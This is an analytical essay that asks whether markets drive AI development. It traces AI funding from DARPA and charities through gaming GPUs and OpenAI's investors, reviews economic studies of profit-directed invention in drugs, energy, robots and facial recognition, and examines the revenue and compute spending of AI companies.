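A trader earns money only from the difference between a forecast and the price, and the price usually reflects what is widely known. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) calculated what a trader would have earned on Kalshi by trading on statistical election forecasts. In the presidential contests, which attracted more than $200 million, every forecast based on polls would have lost money even before fees. One model clearly beat the market in races for the House of Representatives, where the contracts were only six days old. The sample was too small to rule out luck, but one would expect prices to be less accurate in thinly traded markets like these.

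General-purpose systems might do well in such markets, since they could analyze thousands of obscure contracts that no specialist would bother with. Developers have also released stronger models since most of these trials. But the House contracts accounted for less than 0.1% of the money traded on Kalshi's election markets. In larger markets, traders using a general model compete with firms that have private data, faster connections and programs built for one kind of trade. They also compete with everyone else who has bought the same model, and Grossman and Stiglitz's argument implies that this leaves little advantage for any of them.

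## History: who paid for artificial intelligence?

High-Flyer funded DeepSeek out of trading profits, but for most of AI's history the money came from people who weren't seeking a profit. Buyers pay for a product, and investors pay in the hope of a return. Governments pay out of taxes, often for defence, and patrons such as charities and rich individuals give money away. If markets drive the development of intelligent machines, buyers and investors should have paid for most of the important steps, or at least for the ones that nobody else would have funded.

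### The Pentagon's decades

Private money launched the field. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of American government support for computing, the mathematician Claude Shannon brought two young academics, John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, to work at Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, in 1953. Three years later McCarthy and others held the workshop at Dartmouth College that historians usually treat as the start of AI. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500, though its officers had doubts, and companies paid the researchers they sent. IBM looked likely to take the field further, but an internal report in about 1960 advised strongly against broad support for AI, and the company's interest cooled.

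Military agencies supplied about 80 per cent of all federal research money in the 1950s, according to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine. The Air Force paid for almost all of the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems. Its successor, the General Problem Solver of 1957, was the first well-known attempt at general ability and tackled many kinds of puzzle in the way a person would. It had no customers, and the Air Force and the Navy paid for most of the work.

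In 1962 the Pentagon's research agency, now called DARPA, opened an office for computing. The agency provided most of the country's support for AI into the 1990s. One large project at MIT spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives. J.C.R. Licklider, who ran the office, justified the funding by saying that AI would help officers command their forces, but researchers felt almost no pressure to produce anything the army could use. Allen Newell, who helped write the Logic Theorist, later recalled that such support "had not been in our wildest imaginings".

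This freedom didn't last. In 1969, during the Vietnam War, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which allowed the Pentagon to fund basic research only if it had a direct and apparent military use. DARPA's funding for the main universities hardly fell, but its managers began to ask for interim reports and tangible results.

Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a specialist in fluid dynamics, to assess AI. According to McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, the council wanted help deciding which funding requests to grant. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1973), Lighthill promised only a lay person's view after two months of reading and discussion. He was hardest on work that tried to connect practical automation with the study of the brain, especially robotics. *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) shows that the council steered the supposedly independent report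 at the start. It's therefore hard to separate Lighthill's influence from what the council already thought, though many people have blamed him for the "AI winter" that followed, when funding and interest dried up. In America, the Pentagon set up its own panel, and DARPA moved money from robotics to research with a military purpose.

Agar traces Lighthill's criticism to his lifelong belief that the best research stays close to practical problems. Pressure to be useful can therefore come from officials as well as customers. A business that loses one customer can look for others, but a researcher in 1970s Britain had few other places to apply for funding.

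### What the first buyers bought

Speech recognition shows how long it could take to turn funded research into a commercial product. DARPA committed $3 million a year for five years from 1971, against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee, and then declined to renew the programme. Two students who had worked on it, James and Janet Baker, moved to IBM, found it too slow to bring products to market, and left for a subsidiary of the oil company Exxon, which quit the business within three years. In 1982 they founded Dragon Systems, which survived its early years on custom work, government contracts and simpler products. It launched a general-purpose program for natural, continuous dictation in July 1997. Competition pushed IBM to rush out a rival the next month, but the technology had needed about 25 years of support from a changing mix of funders, several of whom gave up.

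The first AI products to sell widely were *expert systems*, programs that apply "if this, then that" rules collected from specialists. They developed from DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of chemical compounds, which Stanford researchers began in 1965 with money from NASA and later DARPA. Its successor, MYCIN, diagnosed blood infections. MYCIN's designers kept the medical rules separate from the code that applied them, so that other people could put in their own rules. In the 1980s companies did so to preserve what employees knew before they retired or lost their jobs. Carnegie Mellon University built one such system, XCON, for the Digital Equipment Corporation, which used it to configure its computers.

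Many buyers reported good returns, but others found the systems brittle, since a small change in knowledge or practice could make them useless. Investors had also backed makers of Lisp machines, expensive computers designed to run McCarthy's programming language Lisp. That business collapsed because ordinary workstations from Sun Microsystems and others improved so fast. Customers had picked the better computer, as the market selection hypothesis predicts, but the computer they picked was cheaper and general-purpose rather than more intelligent.

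Even this boom depended partly on the state. In 1983 DARPA announced the Strategic Computing Program, with a planned $1 billion over ten years, about 60 per cent of it for industry. Federal spending on AI research rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988, and the programme attracted a great deal of venture capital. Lisp-machine makers were therefore selling into a market the Pentagon had helped create.

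Japan's government made a similar bet with its Fifth Generation project, launched in 1982 to build computers for logical reasoning. Such machines suited the rule-based AI of the time but not neural networks, the approach behind today's systems. The Japanese state, the Pentagon and private investors all backed rule-based AI at the same time, so the episode doesn't show whether markets or governments choose research directions better. It does suggest that buyers first rewarded narrow ability. Expert systems, each limited to one small subject, kept selling after the crash, and by 1997 their North American market was still roughly $250 million a year.

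### Who kept neural networks alive?

A neural network learns by adjusting the strengths of connections between simple units, loosely modelled on brain cells. Its main training method, backpropagation, calculates how much each connection contributed to an error. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) dates the invention of backpropagation to 1963 and its reinvention to 1976 and 1988. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues combined it with a network design suited to images. Most of the components therefore existed decades before the field accepted that deep networks, which have many layers, were worth pursuing.

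In the meantime, some of the support came from CIFAR, a Canadian research charity that receives money from governments and private donors. Geoffrey Hinton, a leading advocate of neural networks, told CIFAR that he moved to Canada in 1987 partly because it had offered him a fellowship. In 2004, when few researchers believed in the approach, CIFAR launched a programme on neural computation that Hinton and others had proposed (CIFAR, 2024). Hinton led it, and LeCun and Yoshua Bengio became members. The three later shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour.

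CIFAR has an interest in telling this story, and its money was only part of what kept research on neural networks going. LeCun did his 1989 work at Bell Laboratories, so a company paid for one of the main components. But economists expect firms to spend too little on basic research, and it is hard to see what product would have justified funding neural networks through the years when they did worse than other methods.

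### Chips for games

Hooker says that a research idea wins the *hardware lottery* when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it's better than the alternatives. Neural networks lost for decades because ordinary processors of the period executed instructions one at a time and fetched data from memory through a single channel. Training a neural network requires enormous numbers of multiplications, which a parallel machine could do at the same time. Researchers had called for such machines since the early 1980s.

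Some engineers tried to build specialised chips. Hooker estimates that a new chip typically takes two to three years to develop and costs $30–80 million, which a few laboratories could never repay. Ordinary chips were also doubling in power about every two years, so a specialised chip could be out of date soon after it was finished. Thinking Machines, which made a parallel computer called the Connection Machine, went bankrupt after its initial DARPA money ran out. Hooker blames the failure of several later designs on the lack of a consumer market.

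Consumers paid for faster graphics processing units, or GPUs, year after year to play video games. A GPU calculates the colours of many dots on a screen at once, which happens to use much the same arithmetic as a neural network. In the 2000s, researchers began to train networks on GPUs.

The turning point came in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, at the University of Toronto, entered a contest to identify the objects in photographs. Their network, AlexNet, won easily. They had trained it on 1.2 million labelled pictures for five to six days, using two graphics cards made for gamers. The team wrote that the main limits on the network's size were the cards' memory and how long they were willing to train it, and that they could improve the results just by waiting for faster GPUs and more data. From then on, people who bought graphics cards for gaming were also helping to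 pay for AI research.

The lottery is less random now that chipmakers design for neural networks. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers influence hardware too, since writing software for a new kind of chip helps to create a market for it. But a chip repays its cost only if people use it for more than about three years, so designers favour methods that already have customers. Hooker's example is capsule networks, an attempt to fix known weaknesses in image recognition. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on the accelerators that most AI researchers use. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same worry about today's language models, almost all of which use one design, the transformer. If hardware suits only that design, researchers might never properly test a better one.

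### Advertisers, donors and investors

Once neural networks worked, companies with large profits began investing in them. Google, which then earned about nine-tenths of its revenue from advertising, bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014. Press reports put the price at $400 million or more, and Siegel (2015), in *How Toronto professor Geoffrey Hinton revolutionized artificial intelligence*, mentions "a $400-million boost from Google" for neural networks. Advertisers paid Google for clicks, and its managers chose to spend some of that money on a laboratory that had hardly anything to sell. They had a commercial reason, because better image and speech recognition would improve Google's products, but funding much of DeepMind's work, such as playing Go, was closer to patronage than to buying a product.

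The purchase alarmed Elon Musk, who was obsessed with the idea that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, and his corporate bosses would dominate the technology, according to Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026). In December 2015, Musk, Sam Altman and others started a rival, OpenAI, which described itself as a non-profit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (OpenAI, 2015). It told the American tax authorities in its application for tax exemption that it did not plan to help develop commercial products, according to TRT World's *Nonprofit OpenAI's growth raises questions about charitable compliance*.

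Donors had pledged $1 billion, but OpenAI (2024) says that it received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else. In 2017 its leaders calculated how much compute a machine with general intelligence might need and concluded that they would have to raise billions of dollars a year. Even at $1 billion a year, those donations would have lasted about seven weeks. Musk stopped his quarterly payments in 2017, and the next year OpenAI raised just under half of the $100 million it sought, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*.

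OpenAI (2019) therefore created a company, controlled by the non-profit, that could take investors' money. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission* (2026) gives the later sums.

| Date | Source | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 onwards | Donors | Roughly $135 million received |
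| 2019 | Microsoft | $1 billion |
| By 2024 | Microsoft, in total | More than $13 billion |
| Late 2024 | Several investors | $6.6 billion |
| December 2025 | SoftBank, a Japanese conglomerate | $41 billion |

OpenAI is the best single case in AI's history for the claim that markets drive its development, because largely the same people pursued the same goal first with donations and then with investment. OpenAI's account is self-interested, since it published most of these details while Musk was suing it for abandoning its mission. But the two sides agreed about the cost. The Associated Press' *Could anything but profit steer AI?* (2026) quotes a 2018 email from the trial in which Musk himself wrote that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". The jury found that Musk had sued too late and did not rule on the rest of the case.

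Investors weren't responding to customers, at least at first. In 2019 OpenAI said it would work only on new technology, not commercial products. Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, testified that most of his colleagues had been very sceptical of OpenAI's claims, and that Microsoft was looking for a way to compete with Google in AI research. The case also doesn't show that only investors could have paid. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports Altman's testimony that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough, but OpenAI's leaders were choosing between donors and investors, and a large government could easily afford billions a year.

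The investors' $6.6 billion would have turned into debt unless OpenAI became a more ordinary company, without caps on profit. OpenAI made that change in October 2025. The non-profit kept control, and its stake and related rights were worth about $167 billion at the end of that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It gave away about $41 million in 2025. The non-profit couldn't raise $100 million in 2018, but it now has far more than it once hoped for because it turned to investors.

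### Did markets only scale what the public had paid for?

The view that governments and charities paid for the discoveries and companies only scaled them up fits the decades before 2012 well, although Bell Laboratories is an exception. The National Research Council found that federal money supplied the vast majority of university research funds in American computing and paid for most of the country's early digital computers. Even Apple's assistant Siri came out of a DARPA project, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Understanding United States national AI strategy*. The view is less convincing for the later period because it makes scaling sound easy. By 2017, OpenAI's leaders believed that scale was most of what they lacked, and neither their donors nor any public agency was providing it.

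The rival interpretation is that the discoveries produced weak results until consumer demand supplied chips and data. The chips came from gaming. The data came largely from the web, where people had posted photographs and text for their own purposes and search engines funded by advertising made them easy to find. University researchers then collected and labelled the pictures that AlexNet learned from. Neural networks existed for three decades without working well, and makers of parallel computers went bankrupt, both of which are strong evidence for this interpretation.

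But gamers who bought graphics cards in 2005 were paying for better-looking games, not for machines that solved problems, and Hooker calls the reuse of GPUs a "hardware fluke". Land describes a different process, in which prices direct capital towards intelligence. Land's supporters could reply that an economy with millions of products will produce many useful accidents, and that a planned one would produce fewer. This is plausible, and vacuum tubes are a second example, since engineers used them for radio and radar before they built computers from them. But on this account, markets speed up AI by producing many different products, some of which turn out to be useful for it, rather than by directing capital towards it.

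### What the order of events can prove

The order of events can rule out a cause more easily than it can establish one. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, so the purchase can't have caused AlexNet's success in 2012, and OpenAI's customers can't have paid for the invention of backpropagation, which predates the company. But DARPA's paying first doesn't prove that AI needed DARPA. Without it, IBM might have changed its mind in the 1960s, or the field might have shrunk to a few enthusiasts.

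Dividing the credit may be impossible. If a breakthrough needs both a training method and cheap parallel chips, taking away either one prevents it, so each seems to deserve all the credit. It is more useful to ask how long it would have taken to find a substitute for each.

The training method, backpropagation, probably wouldn't have been delayed very long by the loss of any one funder, because several people invented it separately. Experienced researchers were harder to replace, and AlexNet came out of a group whose leader had worked on neural networks for decades.

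Two experiments give a rough idea of how much gaming chips mattered. In 2012 Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, Hooker reports, researchers did the same task with two cores and four GPUs. Without these gaming chips, a very rich company could still have trained large networks, but a few academics in Toronto could not have. Deep learning would probably still have developed, but later and in fewer organisations.

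A single history can't show how long that delay would have been. Estimating the effect of profit requires studying many inventions in cases where the expected reward changed but little else did.

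## Statistical studies: does profit change what gets invented?

Economists have studied how changes in expected reward affect invention in drugs, energy, robots and factory machinery. Inventors responded in every case, often strongly, which is good evidence that profit influences what gets invented. The evidence is weaker for general-purpose AI, because these inventions were narrow and the machines mostly replaced people doing manual or routine work.

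### Two reasons to invent something

In 1932 the British economist John Hicks proposed that when one input to production becomes more expensive relative to the others, inventors look for ways to use less of it. The modern version of this idea is *directed technical change*, the theory that expected profit influences which inventions people make, not only how many. In *Directed Technical Change*, Acemoglu (2002) argued that plentiful inputs attract inventors as well as scarce, expensive ones, because a tool that works with something plentiful has more potential users.

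Suppose inventors can improve the machines used by skilled workers (Z) or those used by unskilled workers (L). The profit from improving the machines for skilled workers, relative to the profit from improving the others, is proportional to

(p_Z / p_L)^(1/β) × (Z / L)

Here p_Z and p_L are the prices of the goods each group makes, and β is the share of the revenue from those goods that goes to workers rather than machines. The first term is the price effect, since a machine that makes expensive goods is worth more, and the second is the market-size effect.

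The two can work against each other. If the number of skilled workers doubles, machines for them have twice as many users, but the goods these workers make also become more plentiful and therefore cheaper. The net result depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily the economy replaces one group's work with the other's. With technology held fixed, doubling Z/L multiplies the terms as follows.

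| σ | Price term | Market-size term | Relative profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (hard to substitute) | × 0.25 | × 2 | × 0.5 |
| 1 | × 0.5 | × 2 | × 1 |
| 2 (easy to substitute) | × 0.71 | × 2 | × 1.41 |

*Demographics and Automation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2021) cites a historical example from the economist Walker Hanlon. The American Civil War cut off much of Britain's supply of American cotton, and the Indian cotton that replaced it needed different machines. Inventors turned to the more plentiful Indian cotton, and weaving patents rose quickly. Indian cotton at first became cheaper relative to American cotton, but the new machines then raised its relative price above its starting level.

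Directed technical change doesn't automatically favour machines over people. In an economy with many graduates, the most profitable invention may be software that graduates use.

For automation itself, Acemoglu and Restrepo use a simpler rule. A firm automates a task when

W / A > P_M

where W is the wage, A is how much a worker produces relative to a machine, and P_M is the cost of the machine. If a warehouse worker costs £20 an hour and packs 100 boxes, each box costs 20p, and a machine that packs boxes for 25p each isn't worth having. Once the wage passes £25, it is. In this model more expensive labour always encourages automation, both by the firms that buy machines and by the inventors who sell them. How clever the machine is doesn't come into it, and a clumsy machine wins if it's cheap enough.

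### What an ageing population did to drug research

In 1966 the economist Jacob Schmookler called invention "largely an economic activity" and showed that it was correlated with sales. But a good invention creates its own market, so the inventions could have caused the sales. To tell which caused which, researchers need something that changes the reward for inventing but is otherwise unrelated to the science.

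Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, used the American baby boom to test whether market size affects which drugs are developed. They worked out how much people of each age used each kind of drug, then calculated how its potential market would change as the population aged, assuming each age group's habits stayed the same. Drug research forty years later could not have influenced how many babies were born in the 1950s, so it did not cause these changes in market size. As the boomers grew older, fewer new drugs appeared for conditions of the young and more for those of the middle-aged.

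A 1 per cent larger potential market led to 4 per cent more new non-generic drugs, and to 4 to 6 per cent more drugs with an active ingredient new to the American market, which are closer to real breakthroughs. These effects look implausibly large, but Acemoglu and Linn point to other data suggesting that actual spending grows by about 4 per cent when the potential market grows by 1 per cent. Invention therefore grew roughly in proportion to actual spending. Some of the extra drugs may also have been less useful than the ones companies would have developed anyway.

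New drugs also tended to arrive when their market was growing, or a few years before. Because a drug usually takes 10 to 15 years to get from research to approval, companies must have been planning 10 to 20 years ahead. Demand that depends on people's ages is easier to plan for than most kinds, since everyone who will be 60 in twenty years is already 40.

A market in this sense is the people who can pay. Acemoglu and Linn cite the economist Michael Kremer's argument that companies do too little research on malaria because most people who catch it are poor. Companies seeking profit directed research towards the needs of ageing populations in rich countries, which was not necessarily where the need was greatest or the science most interesting.

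### Energy prices and the supply of ideas

Between 1960 and 1980, the typical air conditioner sold by the American retailer Sears became much cheaper but hardly more efficient. Over the next ten years, its price barely changed but it became much more efficient. In a study described by Acemoglu and Linn, the economists Newell, Jaffe and Stavins attribute the change to higher energy prices.

Popp (2002), in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, looked for the same effect in American patents from 1970 to 1994. According to a working-paper version, Popp (1999), the study covers 22 technologies, from solar energy to the reuse of waste heat, and measures each one's share of all successful patent applications in a year. Using shares removes the effect of changes in inventors' general willingness to patent. Popp also used citations in later patents to estimate how useful the existing knowledge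 in each field was to inventors.

Higher energy prices and better existing knowledge both strongly increased patenting. But in most of the fields studied, patenting peaked in the late 1970s, while energy prices kept rising until 1981. Popp's explanation is that research had diminishing returns. He argues that inventors were running out of good ideas that the knowledge of the time could support, so each new invention was harder to find than the last.

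Ley, Stucki and Woerter estimated the price effect using 30 years of data from industries in 18 rich countries. When average energy prices over the previous five years were 10 per cent higher, industries produced 3.4 per cent more green inventions, and the ratio of green to other inventions rose by 4.8 per cent. If both estimates are right, other inventions fell by a little over 1 per cent. Some of the extra green inventions therefore seem to have come from people who would otherwise have invented something else. This fits better with the view that markets change the direction of technology than with the view that they speed it up.

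### Robots where workers are scarce

In 2014 the United States had 8.4 industrial robots per thousand industrial workers, Germany had 17.1 and South Korea had 19.7. Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that age explains much of the difference. Factories rely on younger and middle-aged people for manual work. When a country has fewer of them relative to older workers, their labour costs more, so replacing it with machines is more likely to be profitable.

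A country's age structure might respond to technology, for example if young people emigrate when robots take their jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore predicted ageing from birth rates between 1950 and 1984, before most countries had many robots. Ageing alone explained about 35 per cent of the variation between countries in robot adoption. An increase of ten percentage points in the ratio of workers over 56 to those aged 21 to 55 was associated with 1.6 more robots per thousand workers. The average rise over the period studied was 3 robots per thousand workers.

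Ageing also affected what people invented. The gap in ageing between Germany and the United States corresponds to about 24 per cent more robotics patents relative to other patents. This result is less secure than the one on adoption, because when Acemoglu and Restrepo controlled for each country's total patents and the size of its manufacturing sector, the estimate across all 69 countries shrank and became too imprecise to distinguish from zero. It held up among the richer countries.

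The best-known study of automation and labour scarcity found that countries with older workforces invented machines to do the work of the people they were short of. Ageing didn't raise patenting in computers, nanotechnology or drugs, so these countries hadn't just become more inventive in general. But this also means the study found no such effect on computing, the field AI belongs to.

### Wages and the machine-makers

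Ageing is an indirect measure of the cost of labour. *Induced Automation Innovation* (Hémous, Olsen and colleagues, 2025) measures labour costs directly. Wages and inventions in one country can both rise for some other reason, such as a boom. The study avoids this problem by looking at companies that make factory equipment, which sell it in many countries and so care about the wages their customers pay.

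Suppose one machine-maker does 60 per cent of its business in Germany and another does 10 per cent there. If low-skill wages rise by 5 per cent in Germany alone, they rise by an average of 3 per cent for the first company's customers and 0.5 per cent for the second's. If wages drive invention, the first company should respond more, even if both have their headquarters in the same town. Hémous and colleagues estimated each company's exposure to each country's wages from where it had previously filed patents. They combined this with labour costs in 41 countries and followed 3,236 companies from 1997 to 2011. To find automation patents, they looked for kinds of machinery whose patents often use words like "robot" and "numerical control".

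A 1 per cent rise in low-skill wages led to between 2 and 5 per cent more automation patents two years later. In the example, that is 6 to 15 per cent more for the company that depends on Germany. Higher wages didn't affect the same companies' other machinery patents, such as those for energy efficiency. After Germany's Hartz labour reforms of 2003 to 2005 brought more people into work and held down labour costs, foreign companies with more business in Germany produced fewer automation inventions.

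This is the strongest evidence here for the fourth link, that the reward favours machines over people. It also concerns new inventions, which can lead to further inventions. Many earlier studies looked at firms buying machines that already existed, as American farms did when they lost access to Mexican seasonal workers and bought mechanical harvesters. That effect ends once every farm has a harvester.

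When high-skill wages rose, however, automation patents fell by a similar proportion, probably because automated factories need engineers and technicians, and paying them more makes automation less attractive. The study is therefore harder to apply to AI systems that do high-skill work, such as writing legal briefs or computer code.

### When the police are the customer

Unlike these studies, *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) deals with AI in the modern sense. Chinese companies that develop facial recognition need huge amounts of video of faces, which local police forces have. A company that wins a police contract often gets access to that video along with the fee.

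Contracts can help a company in other ways, such as by improving its reputation or political connections. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared companies that had all won a first police contract. Of these contracts, 387 came from areas with more surveillance cameras than the median and 532 from areas with fewer. Over the next three years, companies with the data-rich contracts released about 1.9 more commercial products (those for private customers such as shops) than the others did, an increase of 20 per cent on their level before the contract. They also released 2.9 more products for government.

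The companies with data-rich contracts were older and better funded to begin with, but the two groups had been releasing software at similar rates before their contracts. The result also held when Beraja and colleagues counted only major releases. The study counts products, so it can't show whether they worked well or sold.

Profit clearly mattered here, since these private companies competed for government contracts and then looked for more customers. But the government gave them data as well as money, and street video, unlike money, is useful mainly for software that watches people. So the government, intentionally or not, influenced what these companies could build for everyone else.

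According to Acemoglu and Linn, the economist Amy Finkelstein found that companies ran more vaccine trials after American authorities recommended hepatitis B shots for all infants, began paying for older people's flu shots and protected manufacturers from some lawsuits. The government had created the profit these companies sought. A study can therefore show that profit drives invention without showing that markets do, if a market means private buyers making their own choices.

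### Inventions nobody can keep

Studies of patents leave out a great deal of research, because people patent inventions whose value they hope to keep for themselves. The economists Richard Nelson, in 1959, and Kenneth Arrow, in 1962, explained why companies do too little of the research that goes unpatented. Their explanation depends on *appropriability*, the share of an invention's value that its maker can keep. For example, a mathematical method might cost £30 million to discover and be worth £300 million to the world. If rivals could read about it and use it free, its discoverer might earn only £15 million, so no sensible company would fund the work.

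Arrow also pointed out that knowledge is hard to sell. A buyer can't judge what an idea is worth without hearing it, and after hearing it has no need to pay. The problem is worst for basic research, whose uses are unpredictable and often turn up in another industry. This helps explain why governments and charities funded so much early AI. It also qualifies the fifth link, because the last steps of an invention can be very profitable even when they depend on earlier steps that markets wouldn't have funded.

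Nelson thought that a company with many lines of business would profit somewhat more from basic research, since it has more chance of using its researchers' unexpected discoveries. A company that sells a general-purpose system is in a similar position, because one improvement in training can raise the value of everything it sells. General-purpose AI may therefore have made it profitable to do some basic research that no maker of chess programs or expert systems could have justified. The company still has to keep the improvement secret for a while, or rivals will get it for free.

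### The "wrong kind of AI"

Acemoglu and Restrepo have also argued, in work on what they call the wrong kind of AI, that companies have too strong an incentive to replace people. One of their reasons is that the United States taxes labour more heavily than equipment and software.

| | Cost before tax | Tax | Cost to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker | £10.00 | 25% | £12.50 |
| Machine | £11.00 | 5% | £11.55 |

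The firm buys the machine and saves 95p. But if the £10 reflects what the worker could produce elsewhere, the country has spent £1 more than it needed to. Acemoglu and Restrepo worry about machines like this one, which take over jobs but barely improve productivity. They would prefer more AI that gives people new tasks, such as tools that help teachers tailor lessons to each pupil.

One reply, which draws on Nelson and Arrow, is that if inventors keep only part of what their inventions are worth, the economy has too little invention of every kind, including automation, and a tax break for machines partly makes up for this. The evidence on ageing also shows that automation can be a sensible response to a real shortage of workers. A tax office can't easily tell good machines from bad ones either, because the same invention can replace people in one occupation and help people in another, as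 Hémous and colleagues note, citing other research. A general-purpose system will almost certainly do both. For example, a lawyer may use it to draft a contract faster, and a client may use it instead of hiring a lawyer.

Tax law still seems to push companies towards automation, because they make decisions based on costs after tax. If automation patents rise by 2 to 5 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in low-skill wages, a modest payroll tax could have a noticeable effect. It is harder to say whether the result is *too much* automation, since nobody has measured the tax break against the value that inventors create but fail to capture. But to the extent that Acemoglu and Restrepo are right, some of the pressure to replace people comes from tax law, which a legislature could change.

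### From drugs and robots to general-purpose AI

The general principle probably carries over. Inventors of very different things responded to expected profit, and it would be odd if AI developers were the exception. Writing software is an obvious target, for instance, because programmers are both numerous and expensive, so the market-size effect and the automation rule both favour it. (Developers also had plenty of code to train on and could check the results automatically, so demand isn't the only explanation.)

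The estimates from these studies don't carry over to AI. Drug companies knew decades ahead which diseases would become more common, while the makers of a general-purpose system have to guess what people will use it for. The wage estimates concern factory machinery, and in them higher high-skill wages are associated with less automation innovation, whereas the simple automation rule would predict more innovation in AI that does professional work. The University of Zurich's *Rising Wages Drive Innovation in Automation Technology* reports that Hémous and colleagues want further research on how rising high-skill wages affect the development of technologies such as AI. Patents are also a poor measure of innovation in a field where companies keep many of their methods secret.

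A direct test would be difficult even with better data. These studies compare drugs for the young with drugs for the old, or machine-makers that depend on Germany with those that don't. A general-purpose system sells to nearly every industry, so a rise in demand from one industry changes the whole product, and there is no similar product without the extra demand to compare it with. Also, only a handful of companies build the leading systems, while the wage study covered thousands of companies.

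This research gives almost no support to the third link, from reward to generality. In every case, a bigger market for one thing led to more inventions for that thing: drugs for an illness, robots for factories, software for police forces. Economists haven't shown that bigger markets for many different things lead somebody to invent one machine that does them all.

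## Industry figures: money, compute and capability

Too few companies make general-purpose AI for economists to study it as they have studied drugs and robots, but the companies' accounts show who pays for it and how much. Supporters of the claim see a loop in those accounts. A more capable system brings in revenue and investment, which pay for the compute and staff to build a still more capable one. If they are right, the first two links of the claim hold for AI companies, since customers reward the best problem-solver and the company they reward grows.

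### The loop in figures

Companies build most of the leading systems. Stanford University's annual *AI Index Report 2026* counts 95 notable models from 2025. Companies built 87 of them alone and another five with universities, while academia built one by itself. The research group Epoch AI picks these models by hand, partly for setting new records, so the list is incomplete and favours developers with the money to attempt a record. The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, to the equivalent of 17.1 million of Nvidia's H100 chips.

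OpenAI's computing capacity and revenue both slightly more than tripled between 2024 and 2025. LexisNexis' *OpenAI CFO says annualized revenue crosses $20 billion in 2025* summarises a blog post by the company's finance chief, Sarah Friar. Capacity rose from 0.6 gigawatts to 1.9, and annualised revenue (a yearly total projected from recent sales) rose from $6 billion to over $20 billion. This fits the loop, but a shortage of chips would explain it more simply. If a company has more customers than its chips can serve, new chips will raise its sales even if its models don't improve. An OpenAI spokesman quoted by Fortune (2025) said that demand for AI exceeded the supply of compute.

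Anthropic, whose Claude models are popular with businesses for writing code, has grown even faster. Its securities filing of November 2026 shows third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (Nolan, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). The number of customers paying it at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months rose from about 950 to 11,900, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. The OpenAI figures below come from an investor presentation described in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).

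| July to September 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | 47% | About 50% |
| Operating loss | $0.6 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | 15% | −109% |

The two companies' revenues aren't quite comparable. *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026) points out that Anthropic counts everything that cloud companies sell on its behalf, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. OpenAI's loss also seems to be an adjusted figure, since it is exactly 109 per cent of revenue, and the full loss may be larger. Even so, customers covered far more of Anthropic's operating costs (about 97 per cent) than of OpenAI's (at most 48 per cent).

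Anthropic spent $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the quarter, more than half of its total costs, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*. It had only about 5,300 employees. Its staff less than tripled over a year in which its revenue rose roughly thirteenfold.

A loop that pays for itself needs each extra dollar of spending to bring in at least a dollar of extra revenue. The accounts allow a rough check. (OpenAI's second-quarter revenue comes from the research firm Sacra, and its annual accounts from ProPakistani's *OpenAI Suffered 8x More Losses in 2025* (2026).)

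| Company and period | Extra revenue | Extra costs | Extra revenue per extra dollar of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 to 2025 | $9.4 billion | $21.5 billion | $0.44 |
| OpenAI, second to third quarter of 2026 | $3.3 billion | $4.1 billion | $0.80 |
| Anthropic, second to third quarter of 2026 | $5.4 billion | $6.9 billion | $0.78 |

Anthropic's costs include a $2 billion charge for matching its employees' donations to charity. Without it, the figure would be about $1.10. The measure also makes any fast-growing company look worse, because money spent on research this quarter may not earn anything until a finished model goes on sale a year later. I read the table as showing a loop that is close to paying for itself at Anthropic and further from doing so at OpenAI.

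### Investors pay for the research

OpenAI's accounts for 2025, which the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified, show what customers paid for and what they didn't.

| OpenAI in 2025 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 13.1 |
| Cost of serving customers | −7.5 |
| Sales and marketing | −5.7 |
| Administration | −1.6 |
| Left over for research | −1.7 |
| Research and development | −19.2 |
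| Operating loss | −20.9 |

Customers paid more than it cost to run the models they used, but the surplus did not quite cover marketing and administration. Investors therefore paid for a little of the marketing and all of the research.

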